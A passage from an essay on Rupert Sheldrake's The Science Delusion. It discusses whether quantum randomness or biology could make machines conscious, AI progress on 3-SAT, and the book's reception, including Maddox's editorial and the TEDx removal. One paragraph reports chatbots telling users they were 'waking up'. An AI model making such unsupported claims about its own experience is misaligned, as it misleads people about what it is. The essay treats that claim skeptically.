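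In 2025, Schilling posted an earlier version on the PhilSci Archive, a philosophy of science repository. He doesn't mention or cite Sheldrake there, and his hypothesis involves no memory passing between similar systems. Success for the quantum network would make undetermined events more interesting, but it would not confirm morphic resonance. To test for that, an experimenter could train a long series of identical networks on the same new task and see whether the later ones learned faster. Sheldrake could dismiss a failure by saying that assembled machines have no morphic fields, unless he had agreed to the test beforehand.

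### Does randomness add a mind?

A supporter of the computational theory can answer the argument about memory by pointing out that the evidence for morphic fields is weak. If the fields don't exist, it doesn't matter that digital computers leave them nothing to work on.

Randomness alone does not give a system consciousness or choice. Connecting a thermostat to a quantum random number generator would make it less predictable, but nobody would think it had become conscious. Schilling notes that two copies of a deterministic system must react identically to the same events, while copies that use quantum randomness can diverge. He describes this as freedom of choice, but two tossed coins can also land differently without choosing anything. Sheldrake would agree that chance is not choice, because he thinks something mental selects the outcome. But then indeterminacy only leaves room for a mind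 to act, and he still has to show that there is one.

His definition of consciousness also seems too narrow. A person lying awake with toothache may have nothing to decide but is still conscious of the pain. If physicists found that every event in the brain was determined after all, most people would conclude that Sheldrake's definition was wrong rather than that they had never been conscious.

Two copies of the same language model, one using a formula for its random numbers and the other a quantum device, could hold equally good conversations, and no user could tell them apart. On Chalmers's principle that the same functional organisation brings the same experiences, changing the source of the numbers should not affect whether the model is conscious. Sheldrake has to allow that it might, which is not absurd, since behaviour is an unreliable guide to experience. But he would need a reason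 to think that the source of the numbers matters so much. Supporters of the computational theory, for their part, can't say why either model should feel anything.

### Seth's biological alternative

Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion about present-day AI without invoking fields that extend beyond the brain. He presents the biological argument of his 2025 paper to general readers in his Noema essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen prize for essays in English, according to Gardels. Seth starts from the idea that life may be essential to consciousness. Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?* lists metabolism, having a body and self-regulation as the features he has in mind. Seth rejects the idea that the brain is a computer made of meat, because what a brain does can't be separated from what it is.

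Engineers can move a program from one ordinary computer to another without losing anything important. If brains do not divide into software and hardware, copying the brain's "program" may leave out whatever makes the brain conscious. A common comparison is with the weather, since a computer can simulate a storm without getting anything wet. Computationalists answer that a simulated calculator really adds. The dispute is over whether simulating a conscious brain would also produce consciousness.

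Seth and Sheldrake both care about systems that maintain themselves, but they draw different conclusions. The Sun has no metabolism, so Seth's view gives no reason to think it is conscious. He would consider a quantum computer no better a candidate for consciousness than a digital one unless it was also alive in the relevant sense, whereas for Sheldrake its indeterminacy might allow it to be conscious. An advantage of Seth's proposal is that it uses only processes biologists already study. But he still can't explain why metabolism should come with experience, so the hard problem remains for him too.

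### Intelligence is a separate question

When Sheldrake discusses AI at length, he tends to move between intelligence and consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he and the psychotherapist Mark Vernon begin with Google's success in predicting how proteins fold. They ask whether it reveals any deeper understanding of nature, then turn to emotional and spiritual intelligence and to what people lose when AI dominates their imagination. The question about protein folding is fair, because a system can predict a protein's shape without giving biologists a theory of why it folds that way. But it concerns understanding, and a better theory of folding would not show whether the system that found it was conscious.

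In 1998 Sheldrake discussed the future of machine intelligence with the ethnobotanist Terence McKenna and the mathematician Ralph Abraham at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He reissued the recording on 31 October 2025 as *Superintelligent AI ... The Weirdest Guest at the Dinner Party*, with a new introduction (Sheldrake, 2025). In the introduction he says that artificial systems now outpace people in speed, reach and memory, and that large language models are very much as McKenna described. He also asks whether the mind can be reduced to code, or whether life depends on "forms of knowing that no algorithm can contain".

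If "knowing" means solving problems, it has become much harder to answer Sheldrake's question in favour of living things. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that on 16 October 2026 one of its internal Claude models, with no human input, found the core of a new method for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many results about how hard other problems are. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a machine-checked proof accompanied that work. But a mathematician can check every step of such a method and learn nothing about whether the model experienced anything while finding it.

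Asking the model would not help much either. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* reports that dozens of people wrote to its author early in 2025 because ChatGPT had told them it was "waking up". Chatbots learn from human writing, including a great deal about feelings, so they could make such claims whether or not they had feelings themselves. The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland told Thought Economics that we do not know whether AI could be conscious, or even how to find out.

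The 3-SAT result does raise one difficulty for Sheldrake, who told Archer that creativity belongs to the conscious side of our nature and that habit is mostly unconscious. If a digital computer can find a method that human experts had missed, either it is conscious, which he doubts, or a system can be creative in at least this sense without being conscious.

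## How did critics and supporters receive the book?

Reviewers of *The Science Delusion* argued about dogma, the paranormal and above all morphic resonance, and said very little about computers. None of the reviews by Colin Tudge, Martin Cohen, John Greenbank and Egil Asprem discussed whether a machine could have a mind. Greenbank came closest in *The Science Delusion by Rupert Sheldrake*, a review for Philosophy Now, where he objected that Sheldrake dismisses cognitive psychology as more materialism and ignores the work of the neuroscientist David Marr.

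Marr treated seeing as a computation. Each eye receives a slightly different picture of a scene, and nearby objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, so a brain can calculate distance from the shift, as can a computer connected to two cameras. Greenbank has a point, because anyone who rejects the computational theory of mind needs to say what is wrong with explanations like this one. But Marr's approach doesn't explain why seeing comes with any experience, so it would not have answered Sheldrake's main objection.

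### "A book for burning?"

A September 1981 editorial in *Nature* did much to shape the reception of the 2012 book. John Maddox, the journal's editor, titled it "A book for burning?" and called Sheldrake's argument in *A New Science of Life* pseudoscience. He thought the proposed tests of morphic resonance were impractical and would be inconclusive, because Sheldrake could always explain a failure by positing another field. Maddox said he did not want anyone to burn the book.

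Readers remembered the editorial's title better than its argument. The physicist Brian Josephson wrote to *Nature* to protest, and in 1994 Maddox told the BBC that Sheldrake's theory was "heresy" and deserved the language popes had used against Galileo. By 1999 he thought the editorial had been "injudicious" and admitted that it had delighted Sheldrake's publishers. Thirty years after the editorial, Colin Tudge still wrote in his review for The Independent that *Nature* had declared the book "fit for burning", leaving out the title's question mark and Maddox's answer to the question.

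Sheldrake compared the editorial's effect on his career to a papal excommunication. Even Greenbank, a hostile reviewer, writes that scientists united against Sheldrake and blocked funding for his research, including research in orthodox fields. Sheldrake had already left Cambridge in 1974 for a crop research institute in India, which he went on advising until 1985, so the editorial was not the reason he lost his Cambridge post. Maddox's editorial probably made other scientists wary of working with him. It also gave Sheldrake's supporters a reason to blame every later rejection on prejudice.

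### What reviewers accepted and what they rejected

The philosopher Mary Midgley, writing in The Guardian, accepted the central argument against materialism. She thought that mechanistic materialism rests on "muddled, outdated notions of matter", a seventeenth-century picture of dead stuff that could never produce life or experience. She left readers to decide whether to accept morphic resonance as well. A modern physicalist could agree that the seventeenth-century picture is wrong but reply that physicists gave it up long ago. Midgley's criticism applies to people who still argue as if matter were inert, but it does not show that minds are non-physical.

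Tudge, a science writer, went further and credited Sheldrake with doing science a considerable favour by exposing beliefs that scientists must hold or risk losing their grants. He thought morphic resonance sounded bizarre but was testable, and he noted that Sheldrake had spent his own money testing it.

Other reviewers liked Sheldrake's criticism of science but not his idea of morphic resonance. Cohen, in Times Higher Education, welcomed the attack on scientists who think their knowledge is nearly complete, but felt that Sheldrake went too far with morphic resonance. He also found Sheldrake too trusting of mainstream medicine and modern farming. Bryan Appleyard, in The Sunday Times, found Sheldrake most incisive on science in general, but called morphic resonance "highly speculative" and wasn't sure that it made sense. The reviewer for the Popular Science book site thought half the book was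 excellent but worried that the other half would put off the readers who most needed it.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne rejected even the part these reviewers liked. On his website, Why Evolution Is True, he asked who believes that only the details remain, and cited plate tectonics and string theory as new ideas from his own lifetime. Coyne is mostly right about working scientists, but some people do hold the view. John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the great discoveries were largely over, and Sheldrake told him in the Scientific American interview that his own science begins where Horgan's ends.

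Graham Lawton, deputy editor of New Scientist, accused Sheldrake of "woolly credulousness" and of embracing fringe ideas uncritically. In a passage that helps explain the charge, Sheldrake describes meeting a holy woman in Rajasthan who, according to her followers, had not eaten for 43 years, and says she did not strike him as a charlatan. Asprem (2012), a historian of religion and esotericism, points out in *Scientific delusions, or delusions about science?* that sincere religious people sometimes use trickery too. He also notes that Sheldrake looks for an unknown source of energy to keep such people alive. Sheldrake would need one only if energy is conserved, which is one of the dogmas he questions.

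Greenbank objects that morphic resonance is an argument from ignorance. Because biologists cannot yet fully explain how an organism gets its shape, Sheldrake invents a field to explain it. This objection is a little unfair, because Sheldrake also makes predictions, including that new compounds should become easier to crystallise. Asprem takes this prediction seriously but offers a more ordinary explanation. Tiny crystals escape from one laboratory, travel on dust, clothing or, in one story, chemists' beards, and seed the same crystals in the next. Chemists have documented this kind of contamination, and drug companies have gone to court over it.

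Experimenters could separate the two explanations by keeping stray crystals out. But Sheldrake weakens his own test. He imagines measuring a thousand new compounds and finding that eight hundred become easier to crystallise while two hundred do not. He would then infer that the two hundred had already formed on other planets, so their habits were old. If he can explain failures this way, it's hard to see what result would count against the theory.

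### Are they dogmas at all?

The main philosophical objection to the book is that science does not need materialism. Scientists look for natural causes because they can test claims about them. Philosophers call this rule methodological naturalism, and scientists can follow it whether or not they believe that anything exists beyond nature. If science requires only this rule, Sheldrake is attacking a doctrine that scientists don't have to accept.

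Asprem likewise distinguishes believing that the world is a giant machine from looking for mechanisms because the search has worked so well. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci extends the point to all ten beliefs in Figs in Wintertime's *Profiles in pseudoscience*, describing them as provisional hypotheses or tentative conclusions.

That description fits tested laws such as the conservation of energy and working assumptions such as the absence of purpose in nature, but not the belief that human consciousness is an illusion. No experiment has established that belief, and no laboratory research depends on it. Some materialists hold it as a philosophical position, and Sheldrake is right to object when they present it as a scientific finding.

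Asprem's best evidence against the charge of dogma is that biologists once argued about mechanism openly. In the 1890s the German embryologist Hans Driesch found that each of the first cells of a sea urchin embryo could grow into a whole organism. A part of a machine can't grow into a whole machine, so Driesch concluded that a non-material principle, which he called entelechy, directs development. Other respected biologists, including the Nobel Prize winner Hans Spemann, worked with non-mechanistic ideas until about 1940. Asprem argues that mechanism prevailed because it explained more.

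Asprem also uses Driesch to question how original Sheldrake is. Both men started as promising experimenters, proposed an invisible organiser of living form and went on to parapsychology. Sheldrake acknowledges Driesch's influence and adds the claim that earlier organisms shape the organiser. The idea's age doesn't make it false, but Driesch's work counts against any suggestion that scientists never considered an alternative to mechanism.

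Sheldrake accepts the distinction between scientific inquiry and the materialist worldview that people confuse with it, according to an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. But he replies that the worldview still determines what scientists study, because "powerful taboos" protect it. A young biologist who wants a career will not apply for funding to study telepathy, whatever philosophers say about the rules of science.

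Methodological naturalism can't justify that reluctance. An experimenter can test whether people know who is phoning them without assuming anything supernatural, and Sheldrake says his fields are part of nature. Scientists who ignore telepathy need some other reason, and they may have very good ones, such as the failure of earlier experiments or a conflict with well-established physics. But an applicant who is refused a grant can't easily tell whether the cause was a good reason or a taboo.

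The reception of the staring experiments gives some support to both sides. In 2005 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to them. Its editor did not insist on the usual blind peer review, because that would have "killed the project at the outset". Sheldrake's supporters can take this as an admission that anonymous scientists would have rejected the work unfairly. Critics can answer that reviewers routinely reject weak papers, and that Sheldrake got a special issue anyway. Taboos may well explain why so few people have done such experiments, but they don't strengthen the results.

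### The TEDx talk

On 12 January 2013 Sheldrake gave a talk on the ten dogmas at TEDxWhitechapel in east London. Local organisers run TEDx conferences under a free licence from TED, an American organisation known for short filmed talks. TED does not approve the speakers in advance. In March, Coyne attacked the video in *TEDx talks completely discredited* (2013), published on Why Evolution Is True, and complained to TED, which opened an online discussion.

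TED took the talk off the TEDx YouTube channel on 14 March, along with one by the writer Graham Hancock, and put both on its blog. In a statement that Coyne quoted in *A victory for real science over woo* (2013), TED said that the talks contained "serious factual errors" and appeared to have crossed into pseudoscience. It gave three main examples from Sheldrake's talk. TED said he had implied that scientists deny that animals are conscious, when most accept it, and had accused physicists of ignoring variations in the constants of nature, when they had published research on the question. It also said that his evidence for morphic resonance had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

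Sheldrake answered each point on TED's blog. He said that many materialists do treat consciousness as an illusion or as something with no effects, and that the old rat-learning experiments had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. On the constants, he repeated his claim that the published speed of light fell by about 20 kilometres per second between 1928 and 1945.

The published values of the speed of light did fall. Two measurements from 1928 and the early 1930s gave 299,778 and 299,774 kilometres per second, while the modern value is 299,792. But the experimenters estimated their uncertainty at about 10 kilometres per second, so each result missed by only around one and a half times its stated error. Several low results in a row are more suspicious, and suggest that physicists stopped looking for mistakes once their answer agreed with the previous one. That would be a failing of the kind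 Sheldrake often criticises, but it is no reason to think light slowed down.

On 18 March, TED published a second statement, which Exopermaculture reposted. TED admitted that its language had been "clumsy" and some of its examples "less than convincing". It crossed out its original reasons and published Sheldrake's replies beside them. When it reposted the talk, it said only that its advisers doubted whether Sheldrake's list described scientific assumptions fairly and saw little evidence for morphic resonance. TED kept what it called a "health warning" because it still considered his answers too far from mainstream science.

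Sheldrake blamed two "militant atheist bloggers", Coyne and the biologist P. Z. Myers, in a news release that Books, Inq. (2013) reproduced. He said most people in the online discussion had opposed removing the talk. He asked for a live debate with one of TED's anonymous scientific advisers, but a spokeswoman told Positive News that TED preferred to continue the discussion online. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, was also disappointed with the critics. According to Tricycle's *Ban Rupert Sheldrake's TED Talk*, he had hoped scientists would explain why they found the ideas so implausible.

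Coyne denied that removing the talk was censorship, since anyone could still watch it. In The NESS (2013), the neurologist Steven Novella argued that TED's whole job is to filter what it publishes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had spoken about AI at several TEDx events, defended Sheldrake and criticised TED for the removal, but he wrote about psychic phenomena, not computers.

"Censorship" is too strong a word for moving a video to another public page. TED still handled it badly, because it accused Sheldrake of factual errors and then could not defend its examples. He can fairly cite this as a case of people condemning his ideas before working out what was wrong with them. It is weaker evidence about what scientists are allowed to study, since TED neither funds experiments nor publishes their results.

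### Later uptake

Sheldrake found allies among researchers who already shared his interests. In 2014 he and seven others, including Marilyn Schlitz, who had run staring experiments with Richard Wiseman, published a "Manifesto for a Post-Materialist Science" in the journal *Explore*. They argued that materialism had narrowed the sciences and held back the study of mind and spirituality. They cited telepathy research and near-death experiences as evidence that minds are more than brain activity, and proposed that mind is as basic a part of the universe as matter.

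*The Science Delusion* at least presents its claims as questions. The manifesto answers those questions without new experiments, so a reader who doubted the evidence in 2012 had no more reason to accept it in 2014.

Some later interest has come from inside biology. In 2021 the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin marked forty years of morphic resonance with an article in the journal *BioEssays*. He disputed Maddox's charge that the hypothesis was untestable, and said that decisive experiments were missing because mainstream scientists did not want to get involved. Steven Rose, however, had tested the hypothesis on day-old chicks, and came away doubting that any result would change Sheldrake's mind.
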